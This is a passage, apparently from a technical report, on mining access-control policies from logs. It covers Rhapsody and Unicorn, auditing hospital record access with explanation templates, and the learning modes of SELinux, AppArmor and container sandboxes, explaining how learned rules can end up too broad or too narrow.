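The usual way to test a miner on a real log is cross-validation, which means hiding part of the log, mining a policy from the rest, and checking whether the policy decides the hidden requests correctly. Cotrini Jimenez gives the small company's log to a decision-tree learner, which produces the policy "all French users; all engineers". This policy decides every hidden request correctly. It is too broad only because it covers French technicians, and the test can't detect this because no French technician has ever requested access.

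Universal cross-validation counts the rest of the possible requests too. The tester still hides part of the log, but computes precision over everything the policy grants outside the part used for mining:

precision = hidden accesses that the policy grants ÷ all its grants outside the training log

So a request that never occurred counts against a policy that grants it. The true and false positive rates still depend only on the hidden entries.

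Suppose the tester hides four of the company's 16 logged accesses, and eight of the other US staff are secretaries. All three policies below decide those four accesses correctly, so ordinary cross-validation gives them the same score.

| Policy | People admitted | Grants outside training log | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers; French managers; French secretaries | 20 | 8 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
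| All French users; engineers | 24 | 12 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Engineers; secretaries; French managers | 28 | 16 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

Rhapsody's policy scores higher than the overly broad one, as intended. But the policy the company wants, in the last row, scores the lowest of the three.

Cotrini Jimenez deliberately accepts this consequence. He argues that the log does not show whether US secretaries should have access, so a miner should lose points for admitting them even if they should have it. He also objects to scoring miners against a known intended policy, because a miner could then gain points for a decision that is right only by chance.

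The argument is reasonable as a rule for how a miner should behave. If neither of two groups appears in the log, and only one should have access, a miner that admits either risks admitting the wrong one. The argument is less convincing as a case against tests with known policies. A guess that is right for one company will be wrong for another, so a miner that guesses would also score badly on a sufficiently varied set of known policies. Such tests would also show how many people a cautious miner wrongly locks out, which universal cross-validation cannot do for groups that never appear in the log. Universal cross-validation would even penalize a miner that admitted the US secretaries because an administrator had confirmed that they should have access.

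The penalty depends on how much people use their permissions. Suppose a rule is entirely correct, 60% of the people under it have used the permission, and the tester hides a fifth of those accesses. The hidden accesses then amount to 12% of the group, and the training log contains another 48%. Among the 52% outside the training log, the rule's precision is 0.12/0.52, or 0.23, and its F1 is 0.375. These scores can rank miners on the same log, but they don't show how close any policy is to the intended one.

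### Results on the real logs

Cotrini and colleagues compared Rhapsody with Xu and Stoller's miner, CN2, a decision-tree learner and APRIORI-SD. They added five invented companies to the real data. In these companies, everyone except people with one particular job could use a given permission, and the logs contained about half of all possible requests. Each miner learned from 80% of a log, and the researchers averaged the results of five runs. They tried several settings for each miner and kept the policy with the highest F1 score among those with a false positive rate below 5%.

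| Miner | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Rhapsody | F1 among the highest on almost every dataset; true positive rate above 80% in most cases |
| Xu and Stoller | F1 of 0 in most cases; ran out of time on the ETH log |
| APRIORI-SD | true positive rate below 40% on the invented companies |
| CN2 | policies at least twice as large as Rhapsody's on the contest log; ran out of time on the UCI and ETH logs |
| Decision trees | policies ten times as large as Rhapsody's on the contest log |

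APRIORI-SD did badly because it accepted rules that were too broad. Its false positive rates were above 10% except under very strict settings, which made it refuse most legitimate requests.

The 80% figure for Rhapsody covers most cases across all the datasets, including the invented companies, where its true positive rate was close to 100%. In those companies, all the permitted jobs used a given permission at the same rate, which suits a method that looks for groups with unusually low use. A later chapter of the thesis describes the true positive rates on four datasets from the contest log as low and attributes this to the log's sparsity. On the hardest real data, Rhapsody did well compared with the other miners but still denied many of the hidden accesses.

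False positive rates near zero are weak evidence too, because they are calculated only from recorded refusals. At ETH, under 1% of roughly 50,000 students had requested access, and the system had refused fewer than 5% of those. There were therefore about 25 refusals at most, and a test would hold out around five of them. A policy could admit thousands of students who had never requested access and still have a false positive rate of zero. Of these measures, only precision would count those students.

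Cotrini and colleagues also checked whether universal cross-validation was better than ordinary cross-validation at choosing between policies. In 80% of comparisons, the policy it chose had an F1 at least as high, and in most cases the improvement was 30% or more. This held for every miner they tested. Cotrini Jimenez describes this F1 as a measure of accuracy on requests outside the log. Universal cross-validation selects for the same thing, so it should do well on this measure. The result shows that the choice of validation method makes a large practical difference, but it isn't independent evidence that the chosen policies were closer to what Amazon or ETH intended.

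### A sparse log can still be complete

The F1 of 0 is hard to compare with the seemingly much better result from Xu and Stoller's miner, which had recovered policies with a semantic similarity of 0.95 from logs that were 60% complete. Log completeness counts only granted permissions, while sparsity concerns all possible requests, including those nobody should make.

In the small company, 16 of the 48 employees have used the permission, so the log contains a third of all possible requests. The system grants the permission to 20 people, so the log is 80% complete relative to the enforced policy. A larger company could have a million possible requests and grant only 10,000 of them. If employees had made all 10,000, the log would be 100% complete but contain only 1% of possible requests.

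The completeness of the Amazon and ETH logs is unknown, because the logs don't show who had access but didn't use it. If 7% of Amazon's employees had permission to use some resource, a log in which 7% had used it would be complete. If half had permission, the same log would be 14% complete. The experiments therefore don't show at what level of completeness Xu and Stoller's method stops working.

They do show that it added almost nothing useful on these datasets. Its true positive rate was close to zero, meaning that its rules admitted hardly any of the users in the hidden part of the log. A list of the people in the training log would have done no worse. Cotrini Jimenez says it failed because the method is meant for logs in which the system has already decided a large share of all requests. The data may also have been a poor match for it. In its handwritten test policies, much of the generalization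 comes from comparing users with resources, and the Amazon data contained nothing to compare.

### Unicorn puts a price on each kind of error

Rhapsody mines only attribute rules, so a company with a different policy language would need a different algorithm. *The Next 700 Policy Miners* (Cotrini, Corinzia and colleagues, 2019) presents Unicorn, a general method for building miners. The designer supplies a logical formula that describes how policies in the language decide requests, and an objective function that measures how bad a policy is.

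For attribute rules, the formula says that a request succeeds if the user and the resource have every attribute value that at least one rule requires. The policy then comes down to a long series of yes-or-no settings, such as whether rule 3 requires the user to be an engineer. When mining from a log, the cost of a policy is a weighted sum:

cost = λ₀ × size + λ₁ × logged accesses denied + λ₂ × logged refusals granted + λ₃ × unlogged grants

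Trying every combination of settings would take far too long. Unicorn instead gives each setting a probability of being "yes" and updates the settings one at a time, using the current probabilities of all the others to estimate the cost of each answer:

P(answer) ∝ exp(−β × expected cost with that answer)

At first β is small, so the probabilities stay close to even and a poor early choice does little harm. The program raises β after each round, which pushes every setting towards the answer with the lower objective value, and at the end it picks the more probable answer for each setting. This is called deterministic annealing. The program treats the settings as independent to keep the calculation manageable. They aren't independent, so Unicorn can't guarantee, as Rhapsody does, that it will find every rule that qualifies.

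The cost function replaces Rhapsody's fixed limits with weights. Suppose the size of a policy is its number of conditions, and λ₀ is 1. Rhapsody's policy for the small company has five conditions and four unlogged grants, so it scores 5 + 4λ₃. The broader policy "all French users; engineers" has two conditions and eight unlogged grants, so it scores 2 + 8λ₃. When λ₃ is below 0.75, the broader policy scores lower and the French technicians get access. With the limits chosen above, Rhapsody would never give them access, however much simpler that made the policy.

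On the four contest datasets, the Unicorn miner's true positive rates were within 5% of Rhapsody's. Its policies were substantially smaller, and their precision was similar or higher, in some cases much higher. Cotrini Jimenez concludes that the miner outperforms Rhapsody. It does seem to be an improvement where administrators have to read the policy and want few unlogged grants, but true positive rates on sparse logs remained low. The researchers measured precision by universal cross-validation, so the gain in precision again means fewer grants without support in the log.

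Unicorn's other advantage is that it works for different kinds of policy. The researchers used it to build what they believe were the first miners for XACML and for a form of RBAC with conditions on time and place. XACML is a standard language in which policies can contain other policies. In the extended form of RBAC, a role might apply only near the main building during working hours. True positive rates for these miners were above 75% in every case, although the time-and-place test used a single invented policy.

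### Misuse and mistaken refusals in the log

Neither miner can recognize a logged access as misuse. In the small company, the enforced policy mistakenly lets French technicians use the permission. If one of them starts using it, the technicians' confidence rises to 1/4. This is still below the K of 0.3, so Rhapsody rejects "all French users" as before, and the mined policy denies the technician access. If a second technician starts using it too, the confidence reaches 2/4. The rule then has a reliability of 0.5 and Rhapsody accepts it, which gives access to all four technicians and any the company later hires in France.

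In a large group, misuse by a smaller share of members can make the whole group's access look legitimate. With a K of 0.07, nine people out of 120 are enough. Because Rhapsody ignores how often people use their access, nine people who each opened a file once by accident would count as much as nine who needed it every day.

A mistaken refusal has an even stronger effect, because Rhapsody discards every rule that would grant a refused request. Four of the US engineers should have the permission but don't. If one of them requests it and is refused, Rhapsody discards both "all engineers" and "US engineers" because of that single log entry. No remaining rule covers the four US engineers who already use the permission, so they would lose it under the mined policy.

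Unicorn would handle this case better with suitable weights. Keeping the "all engineers" rule would grant one refused request, while dropping it would deny four logged accesses, so the rule stays if both kinds of error have equal weight. But the cost function also gives denying the two French technicians' accesses the same weight as denying anyone else's.

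## Hospital access logs and staff who read records without need

Rhapsody and Unicorn both treat a logged access as evidence that the person should have that access. This assumption is risky in hospitals, which deliberately let staff open far more patient records than they need and rely on reviewing the log afterwards to catch abuse.

### Why hospitals grant access first and audit later

*Explanation-Based Auditing* (Fabbri and LeFevre, 2011) describes two problems with using detailed policies to restrict access to hospital records. Residents and medical students may change departments every week, so a detailed policy goes out of date almost as soon as someone writes it. A policy that is too strict can also keep staff from information they need to treat a patient. In *Curiosity is not an excuse*, Arnold (2026), head of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection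 regulator, likewise says that patients can come into someone's care with little warning and that safe treatment depends on fast access to their records. He adds that being able to view a record is not the same as having a legitimate need to view it.

A hospital deliberately makes its enforced policy broader than its intended policy. A nurse can open almost any record because nobody knows in advance which patients the nurse will treat. Eva, by contrast, could read the office ledger because an administrator forgot to remove a permission.

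Checking the log afterwards is hard because it is so large. In one week at the University of Michigan Health System, about 12,000 users opened the records of 124,000 patients some 4.5 million times. Fabbri and LeFevre say that hospitals commonly investigate complaints and monitor the records of famous patients. Some also use preset rules that flag risky accesses, such as opening a relative's or co-worker's record. Hedda, Malin and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Auditing Rules for Electronic Health Record Systems*, note that little research had tested whether such rules find improper access.

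### Emergency overrides

Some hospitals restrict access by role but add an emergency override, known as "break the glass". The system typically shows users a warning that they don't normally have access to the record and prompts them for a reason. If they go ahead, it opens the record and logs the access as an exception.

These override entries can show where the written policy blocks necessary work, which an ordinary access log can't. In the office, the system blocked Ben from editing the ledger, so a log of successful actions never showed that he needed to. With an override, he could have made his correction and left a record of that need. But someone who overrides the system to read about a neighbor leaves the same kind of entry, and the reason they type in may be false.

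Røstad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined logs from a Norwegian hospital system and found that staff's uses of overrides were "too frequent and widespread to be considered exceptions". In their view, overrides threaten patients' privacy, so hospitals should limit and audit them.

Auditing works best if overrides are rare. An auditor can ask about every override if there are 20 a day, but if there are 2,000, the auditor can check only a sample, most of which will probably be routine. Overrides that common also suggest that the roles don't fit the work, since curiosity alone is unlikely to explain so many.

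### Turning recurring exceptions into policy

If staff keep needing the same exception, the hospital could change its rules to allow it. Bhatti and Grandison (2007), in *Towards Improved Privacy Policy Coverage in Healthcare Using Policy Refinement*, propose finding recurring practices that the written policy doesn't cover and adding them to the policy. *Regulatory Compliance and the Correlation to Privacy Protection in Healthcare* describes PRIMA, a system for this, and argues that refinement can improve patients' privacy as well as bring the policy closer to what staff do.

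Suppose a hospital has 1,000 accesses in a day. The written policy covers 700 of them, and staff use the override for the other 300. In 200 of those 300, a ward nurse opens the record of a patient about to arrive from the emergency department. A rule allowing this would raise the policy's coverage from 70% to 90% and leave the auditor with 100 exceptions to check.

Suppose that 60 of the remaining 100 accesses are by security guards reading patient records out of curiosity. A rule allowing these accesses would raise coverage to 96% but make the policy worse. The guards would no longer need the override, so the log would stop marking their accesses as exceptions, and the auditor would lose the best clue to the misuse.

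A hospital can avoid turning violations into rules by requiring several people to make the same exception before the policy allows it. This keeps one employee's bad habit out of the policy but fails when a whole group misbehaves. A privacy officer could also review each proposed rule, and would probably notice that guards have no part in treatment.

### The guards at Yakima Valley Memorial Hospital

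The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which enforces the country's medical privacy rules, investigated a case much like this one at a hospital in Washington state. According to HHS's *Yakima Valley Memorial Hospital in Washington settles breach that affected 419 people* (2023), a breach report stated that 23 security guards in the emergency department had used their logins to read medical records "without a job-related purpose". The records belonged to 419 people, an average of at least 18 per guard, and contained names, addresses, insurance details and some treatment notes.

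The breach report dates from February 2018, and the parties settled in May 2023. The hospital agreed to pay $240,000 and to let HHS monitor it for two years. HHS's *Yakima Valley Memorial Hospital Resolution Agreement and Corrective Action Plan* says the settlement is not an admission of liability. It also requires the hospital's policies to include access controls that admit only people with the right to use a system.

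HHS did not say how many guards worked at the hospital. If there were 30, of whom 23 looked at records, and reading patient records counts as a single permission, the rule "guards may read records" has a confidence of 23/30, or 0.77. In the earlier example of the company with French and US staff, the correct rule for engineers had a confidence of only 0.67. The crude miner from the office example, which gives a group a permission if at least half its members have used it, would accept the guards' rule.

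Rhapsody also checks the subgroups. Suppose the hospital has 1,000 employees, of whom 600 have read records, including the 23 guards. Cotrini Jimenez's guidelines would then put the minimum group size at 10 and the minimum reliability at 0.6. The guards divide evenly into two shifts:

| Group | Guards | Have read records | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day shift | 15 | 11 | 0.73 |
| Night shift | 15 | 12 | 0.80 |
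| All guards | 30 | 23 | 0.77 |

If shift is the only other attribute, the rule's reliability is the lowest of these values, 0.73. Rhapsody would accept the rule, because no refusal in the log contradicts it. The mined policy would give access to the seven guards who had never looked, and to every guard the hospital hired later.

If all 15 night guards but only eight day guards had read records, the day shift would score 0.53 and Rhapsody would reject the rule for guards in general. It would still accept "night guards may read records", which would have a confidence of 1. If 90% of all employees had read records, the minimum reliability would be 0.9, and the original rule and its two shift-based versions would fail. A rule for a legitimate group would also fail if only 80% of its members had needed the records so far.

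Treating each patient's record as a separate permission does not solve the problem. The average user in Michigan opened the records of about 42 of the 124,000 patients in the log, or 0.03%. A doctor's work and a guard's browsing could both amount to a few dozen records of the 124,000. The noise filters described earlier would not help much either, because they tend to keep permissions that most of a group uses.

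### Asking why someone opened a record

Fabbri and LeFevre look for a reason for each access, which the hospital's database often contains. For example, an appointment between Alice and Dr. Dave explains why he opened her record. An appointment with someone else explains it only if the database also connects that person to Dr. Dave.

Formally, an explanation is a path through the database that starts at the patient in a log entry and ends at the user in the same entry. The path for a direct appointment is short:

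patient in the log → patient's appointment → doctor named in the appointment → user in the log

A longer path could go from that doctor to their department and then to a colleague there. Fabbri and LeFevre call these general forms explanation templates because each one can explain many accesses.

Their program can find templates automatically. It starts from the patient and extends each path one link at a time, dropping any path that fits less than 1% of the logged accesses. Like Rhapsody, it then skips every longer path built on a dropped one. From six days of Michigan data, the program found 277 templates, few enough for an administrator to review by hand.

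The administrator therefore reviews reasons for access, which is much less work than reviewing each access. A template based only on appointments would not explain why the Yakima guards opened patients' records, however many guards did so, because patients don't make appointments with guards.

### What share of accesses had an explanation

Fabbri and LeFevre first wrote some templates by hand and later tested templates their program found. The results depend heavily on whether repeat accesses count.

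| What counts as an explanation | Accesses tested | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment, visit or document involving the user | First accesses, whole week | 11% |
| The same, or an earlier access by the same user | All accesses, whole week | 90% |
| The same, or a link through a work group | All accesses, seventh day | over 94% |
| Mined templates, also using tests, medication and X-rays | First accesses, seventh day | about 73% |

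The 94% figure is less impressive than it looks because about 89% of the accesses were repeats. The week's log contained 4.5 million accesses but only about 500,000 different combinations of user and patient. The template for repeat accesses explains every repeat because the same person had opened the record before. If a guard opens a patient's record on Monday and again on Tuesday, the template explains Tuesday's access even though Monday's has no explanation. An auditor could avoid this by accepting a repeat only if the first access had its own explanation.

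First accesses are a better test. The basic templates explained only 11% of them, mainly because the database records an appointment under the doctor's name, but nurses and other colleagues also open the patient's record. Department codes didn't fully solve this, since doctors and nurses who work together often have different codes.

Fabbri and LeFevre therefore inferred work groups from the log. If n people have opened a patient's record, any two of them gain 1/n² in similarity:

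similarity of two users = sum of 1/n² over all patients whose records both have opened

Suppose two users have opened the same two records, one that a third person also opened and one that nobody else did. Their similarity is 1/9 + 1/4, or 0.36. A record that 40 people have opened adds only 1/1,600, so a famous patient's record adds little to the similarity of the people who looked at it. A clustering program then sorts similar users into groups. One group clearly matched the cancer center, and another combined psychiatric staff with the medical students training there that week.

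These groups explain many more accesses, but they can also explain misuse. Suppose a guard in an emergency department reads the records of 18 patients, and the same doctor and nurse are the only other people who open them. The guard's similarity to each of them is 18/9, or 2, the same as if the guard had helped to treat all 18 patients. If the clustering program puts the three in one group, the doctor's visits with patients will explain the guard's accesses too.

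The Michigan experiment was not designed to detect this. To measure how often templates explained accesses they shouldn't, Fabbri and LeFevre added one fake access for every real one, pairing users and patients at random. With the broadest inferred groups and the basic templates, more than 90% of the explained accesses were real. Adding data on tests, medication and X-rays lowered this to 66%. However, random pairs are easy to recognize, because only about three in every 10,000 possible pairs occurred in the real log. Someone who snoops on a patient in their own department would be much harder to detect.

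### What an unexplained access means

An access is unexplained if the program found no reason for it in the database. Fabbri and LeFevre found many unexplained accesses among nurses who help other departments with intravenous lines, because the data didn't record why each nurse had treated a patient. Anesthesiology, the paging service and the department that manages health records also had many. For about a quarter of first accesses, the data contained no appointment, visit or document for the patient, which they mostly attribute to gaps in the data.

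At Michigan's volume, if 6% of accesses were left unexplained, auditors would have almost 39,000 to check every day. If ten of those were misuse, about 1 in 3,900 unexplained accesses would be improper. More data can shorten the list. Fabbri and LeFevre (2012), in *Explaining accesses to electronic medical records using diagnosis information*, added patients' diagnoses, which might explain, for example, why a cancer nurse opened the record of a patient with a tumor. Internet2's *Analysis and Tools for Auditing Insider Accesses* (2017), a summary of the later commercial version, claims that the software filters out 95–99% of accesses and ranks the rest by how suspicious they are. The figure comes from the developers and doesn't measure how much misuse the filter removes.

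Recent British figures also show that suspicious accesses often turn out to be harmless. Eastern Eye's *NHS staff accessing patient records* reports that 79 hospital and ambulance trusts recorded 3,029 incidents of inappropriate access over five years. Some trusts said their figures reflected active monitoring and investigation of potential breaches, not confirmed deliberate snooping. One ambulance service found legitimate reasons for many of the accesses its audits had flagged. At a hospital in King's Lynn, all but one of 107 recorded cases involved staff looking at their own records.

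Groups of staff also snoop. The same article reports that Nottingham University Hospitals dismissed 15 employees for opening the records of people attacked in the city in 2023, and gave written warnings to 17 more. In another case, about 40 staff opened the record of a three-year-old boy who had fallen into a crocodile pit. *NHS staff snooping on medical records is 'disgraceful breach of patient trust'* (Henrys, 2026) reports that the hospital was checking whether all of them had a legitimate reason. The number of staff alone could not show whether they did, because treating a badly injured child can take many people.

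A false alarm can now lead to a British staff member's suspension. NHS England's *NHS staff suspected of snooping on patient records to be immediately suspended*, published in September 2026, asks every trust to suspend suspected employees and cut off their computer access while it investigates. If a trust acted on every unexplained access, it would soon suspend many people who had done nothing wrong. It is safer to use explanation templates to decide which accesses an auditor should look at first.

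The same templates could serve as access rules, for example by letting doctors open a record only if the patient has an appointment with them or a colleague. Whenever appointment data was missing, the system would then wrongly deny a doctor access, perhaps during an emergency. If the hospital uses the templates only for auditing, missing data takes up some of an auditor's time but doesn't interrupt the patient's treatment.

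### Recent work on detecting improper access

Much of the newer research focuses on detecting unusual behavior. *Enhancing healthcare information security through VAE-driven anomaly detection in EHR access patterns* (Iqbal, Raoof and colleagues, 2026) uses a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each access pattern into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct it. After training on typical behavior, the network reconstructs ordinary patterns well and unusual ones badly, so a large reconstruction error is a warning sign. The researchers want it to catch behavior such as opening records at odd hours, in unusually large numbers, or from other departments.

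The model achieved an F1 of 0.93 and beat two older anomaly-detection methods. But Iqbal and colleagues generated the access logs themselves, so the score measures how well the model finds simulated misuse. They say tests on real audit logs are rare, partly because privacy rules make the data hard to get.

*Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection for Cross Provider Health Data* (2026) finds similar weaknesses in early research on detecting improper access. The logs gave little context, most studies covered only one healthcare provider, and there were no validated measures of success. One method it describes, from 2014, compares each user's accesses with those of similar users.

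A comparison of this kind could miss the Yakima guards. If 23 of 30 guards read records, a guard who does so looks normal, and the seven who don't look unusual. A neural network trained on the same log could likewise learn that guards read records. Someone would have to remove the guards' accesses before training either method, which requires knowing that those accesses were improper.

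## Learning modes in SELinux and AppArmor

Access rules can apply to programs as well as people. An attacker who takes over a web server can normally read everything the server's user account can read, which may be far more than the server needs to deliver web pages. SELinux and AppArmor are extensions of Linux that restrict each program to the actions its rules allow. Both come with tools that write such rules from a log. Unlike the logs from Amazon or the hospitals, this log mainly records violations, meaning actions that the current rules don't cover.

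### How the two systems confine a program

SELinux, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) originally developed, puts a label on every process and file. Red Hat's *Using SELinux*, a guide from a company that sells a version of Linux, reduces the system to one question, whether a subject may perform an action on an object. The most important part of a label is its type. The Apache web server runs with the type `httpd_t`, web pages have the type `httpd_sys_content_t`, and files in people's home directories have the type `user_home_t`. A simplified rule for reading web pages looks like this:

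```
allow httpd_t httpd_sys_content_t:file read;
```

SELinux refuses anything that no rule allows. In permissive mode, it logs these violations but lets them happen.

AppArmor identifies files by their paths instead of labels. Each confined program has a profile, and according to SUSE, another Linux distributor, the program can use only the files, kinds of access and capabilities listed there. Capabilities are the separate powers that make up an administrator's control of the machine. Ordinary Linux file permissions still apply under both systems, so a program can access a file only if those permissions and the SELinux or AppArmor policy both allow it.

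### Complain mode

AppArmor's version of permissive mode is complain mode, which administrators use to develop profiles. They start a program with a nearly empty profile, use the program's features, and let AppArmor log every access the profile doesn't cover. According to the manual for *aa-genprof* (2025), the tool that manages this process, the administrator keeps running the program and scanning the log until no new violations appear. The tool then switches the profile to enforcement.

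During each scan, the administrator decides what to do about each logged access. The manual for AppArmor's scanning tool, *aa-logprof*, lists choices that include allowing the access, denying it and ignoring the event. The default is to allow if the program was in complain mode and to deny if AppArmor was enforcing the profile. The same access can therefore have opposite defaults, depending only on the mode in which AppArmor recorded it.

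The administrator can also widen a rule before accepting it. If a program opened `/usr/share/themes/foo/bar/baz.gif`, pressing "g" three times changes the path to `/usr/share/themes/**`, which covers everything under the themes directory. The wider rule lets the program open pictures it did not use during the test, but also files it may never need. When the tool suggests patterns of its own, it preselects the shortest one.

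A third system, TOMOYO Linux, skips the question during learning and automatically adds the missing permissions to the policy (*TOMOYO Linux*, 2026). The administrator then reviews the policy, tests it in a mode that only reports violations, and decides when to freeze and enforce it.

### A stylesheet with the wrong label

SELinux's tool, audit2allow, reads logged denials and writes rules that would have allowed them. A bug report on Red Hat Bugzilla (2016) contains a typical denial, shortened here to the main fields, with only the type left from each label:

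```
avc: denied { read } comm="httpd" name="styles.css"
scontext=...:httpd_t:... tcontext=...:user_home_t:...
tclass=file
```

The web server tried to read a stylesheet, a file that controls how web pages look, and SELinux refused because the file had the type for home directories. This often happens when someone writes a website in their home directory and then moves it to the server's directory with the `mv` command, which can leave the old labels in place. From this line, audit2allow would produce the following rule:

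```
allow httpd_t user_home_t:file read;
```

The rule lets the web server read any file with that type, including people's private documents, not just the stylesheet. Suppose the machine has 50 users with 2,000 files each in their home directories, and the website has 40 mislabeled files. The rule then covers 100,040 files, of which the server should read 40, so its precision is about 0.04%. Ordinary file permissions may still keep the server out of the private files, but SELinux would no longer protect them if someone set those permissions too loosely.

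The maintainer who answered the bug report recommended correcting the labels instead. For a site in the standard directory, the command would be:

```
restorecon -Rv /var/www/html
```

This resets each file to the default label for its location. The stylesheet becomes `httpd_sys_content_t`, which the web server is already allowed to read, so the policy needs no new rule. If the site is in an unusual directory, such as `/srv/myweb`, the administrator first has to configure SELinux to label files there as web content.

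The file's label was wrong, but audit2allow can only change SELinux's rules, which were correct. A miner of attribute rules makes the same kind of mistake when it relies on a faulty personnel record.

One generated rule is often not enough to get the program working. A program usually has to search a file's directory and open the file before reading it, so if SELinux blocks the search, the log never shows the later steps. The University of Bristol's *SELinux context, web-servers and moving files into place* tells administrators either to switch temporarily to permissive mode or to repeat the procedure until the web server gets far enough. Permissive mode reveals all the missing permissions at once, but SELinux doesn't protect the machine while that mode is on.

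### What the documentation says about generated rules

Rhapsody discards any rule that would grant a refused request, while audit2allow proposes a rule because of the refusal. The reason is that most SELinux denials are signs of misconfiguration, according to Red Hat's *Troubleshooting problems related to SELinux*, so the program usually did need the access. But the guide says administrators should turn to audit2allow only after checking the labels, and then whether they have changed the program's configuration without updating SELinux to match. SELinux's alert tool gives similar advice. For another mislabeled web file, reported on Red Hat Bugzilla, it ranked relabeling first and a generated rule last, with a confidence score of 1.41.

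The NSA's *audit2allow* manual warns against "blindly implementing the sometimes broad changes" the tool recommends, and says that defining a new type that covers only the necessary files is often better. Red Hat's older guide, *Allowing Access*, recommends posting generated rules to a mailing list so that others can review them.

For a sensitive file, even a precise rule can be dangerous. Android Open Source Project's *Validate SELinux*, a guide for phone manufacturers, gives the example of a storage program called `rmt_storage` that tried to read and write a device file representing the memory of the kernel, the core of the operating system. The tool turns the denial into this rule:

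```
allow rmt kmem_device:chr_file { read write };
```

A program that can write to kernel memory could take over the whole device, and relabeling would not help because the label is correct. According to the guide, the right response in such a case may be to change the program rather than the policy.

Manufacturers have not always followed this advice. Android Open Source Project's *Write SELinux policy* says that a manufacturer's own rules should make up 5–10% of the policy on a device, but on two devices they made up 50% and 40%. After a security review, both policies became much smaller without any loss of function, almost entirely because the reviewers had removed unnecessary permissions. The guide says that many of these were "likely" copied from audit2allow without checking, so their origin is less certain than the fact that they were unnecessary.

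### Rare behavior that the test run misses

A profile learned from a test run can also grant too little. In an older AppArmor guide, Novell tells administrators to make the program access every file it needs, which can take days or weeks. Even then, a backup program may never have run out of disk space, or a mail server had to recover from a damaged file. If handling such an error requires a permission the program didn't use during the test run, the profile will deny that permission when the error first occurs. *Mining Sandboxes for Linux Containers* (2017) calls this incompleteness the fundamental limitation of learning from a program's executions.

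In *BEACON*, Kang, Marin and colleagues (2025) measured how much a simple test run misses. They studied containers, packaged applications that run separately but share one kernel. Containers use system calls to have the kernel perform tasks such as opening a file. Docker, a widely used program for running containers, blocks only 44 system calls by default and leaves most of the more than 300 others available. Each available call gives an attacker another possible way into the kernel.

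Kang and colleagues ran official Docker images, the templates from which containers start, and recorded which system calls and capabilities the containers used. They then repeated the runs with different startup options or simulated user requests.

| What changed | Images tested | Images using at least 5% more system calls | Images needing extra capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten startup options | 167 | 85 (51%) | 10 needed over 20% more |
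| Eight workloads | 71 | 28 (39%) | 3 needed 10% more |

The study's figure of 16.5% more system calls comes from 15 images that showed large increases. For about half the images, the startup options made little difference. But even one missing call can cause a failure. The database Redis saves data to disk only after someone has written to it, so a profile learned while it was idle would omit the calls for saving. Redis would start normally under that profile and then fail when the first data arrived. Other containers would not start if the administrator turned on a common option that was off during learning.

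Testing every combination of options and workloads would take too long, so Kang and colleagues checked whether they could test each option and workload separately and combine the resulting lists of calls. In 62.5% of 384 tests, the combined list matched the calls the container made when two conditions applied together. In the rest, it differed by one call. Testing separately makes it practical to cover many ordinary conditions, but these tests covered only two options and two workloads.

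Their tool, BEACON, leaves the choice between security and reliability to the operator. It gives each profile two scores:

functionality = tested conditions in which the container has every call it used ÷ all tested conditions

security = 1 − (highest severity of any known vulnerability linked to an allowed call or capability ÷ 10)

Suppose a container used a call in only one of ten tested conditions, and the call is linked to a vulnerability with a severity of 8 out of 10. Allowing the call gives a functionality of 1 and a security of at most 0.2. If the most severe vulnerability linked to the remaining calls has a severity of 3, blocking the call raises security to 0.7 and lowers functionality to 0.9. The severity ratings come from public records of past vulnerabilities, because the log doesn't contain them.

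Like the test run, the functionality score does not cover calls that a program needs only after a failure such as a full disk or a damaged file. The workloads varied the kind of request, the record size and the number of simultaneous clients, but did not include these failures. A profile that blocks all such calls can still get a perfect score.

### Reading the program's code

Unlike an employee, a program has code that analysts can examine for actions it has not yet taken. Static analysis lists every system call the code might make, without running the program. *From Hypervisor to Container* (2026), a survey of cloud security, reports that the static analysis tool Confine disabled at least 145 system calls across 150 Docker images without a test workload.

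Static analysis tends to allow too much, because it includes code that a particular container never uses. When Kang and colleagues compared the tools on 54 images, BEACON's profile allowed over 100 fewer calls than Confine's for about 80% of the images, even when BEACON kept every call it had recorded. They attribute the difference to overestimation by static analysis. That probably explains much of it, but the extra calls could also include some that a program makes only when something goes wrong, and the test runs can't distinguish these from calls the container never needs.

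Smaller profiles block more attacks. For 45 listed vulnerabilities, BEACON's stricter profiles protected about 85% of images on average, compared with about 60% for Confine's. One of these vulnerabilities, Dirty COW, let attackers change read-only files using the `madvise` system call. Of 71 images, 22 never made this call in testing, so BEACON could block it for them. Another six made it only under some conditions, so the operator had to choose between allowing the call and risking an attack, or blocking it and risking a failure.

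### An attack during the learning period

Another advantage of static analysis is that an attack during a test run cannot add anything to the list. The AppArmor manual warns against using complain mode in a hostile environment, because AppArmor may log bad behavior that then ends up in the profile.

Suppose a company puts a new web server online in complain mode, and an intruder uses a flaw in its upload form to copy a backup of the customer database. AppArmor permits the access and logs it, with these main fields:

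```
apparmor="ALLOWED" operation="open" profile="/usr/sbin/webserver"
name="/var/backups/customers.sql" requested_mask="r"
```

When the administrator scans the log, the tool offers to add the backup file to the profile, with "allow" as the default answer. If the administrator accepts, the profile will still permit the theft after the company turns on enforcement. An alert administrator would notice that a web server has no reason to read backups, but the entry may be one of hundreds.

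The danger remains under enforcement if the administrator later uses a tool like audit2allow. SELinux might block the same intruder and log the denials, but if the administrator then gives the whole log to audit2allow, the resulting rules would permit the next attempt. Red Hat shows how to select only the denials from one program, which excludes unrelated events but still includes any denials caused by an attack on that program. *Characterizing SEAndroid Policies in the Wild* (2015), a study of SELinux policies on Android phones, says that the tool cannot distinguish intended from malicious behavior.

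Ignoring rare events would not solve the problem, because some of them are legitimate. A program may open its recovery file only once, after a crash, just as the clerk files the tax return only once a year.

Kang and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that their images are free of malicious code and that nobody attacks them during profiling. These assumptions are reasonable in an isolated laboratory. But they also suggest replaying traffic from containers already in public use, to make the tests more realistic. That traffic could include attacks, and if a replayed attack succeeded, the profile would include the system calls it used.

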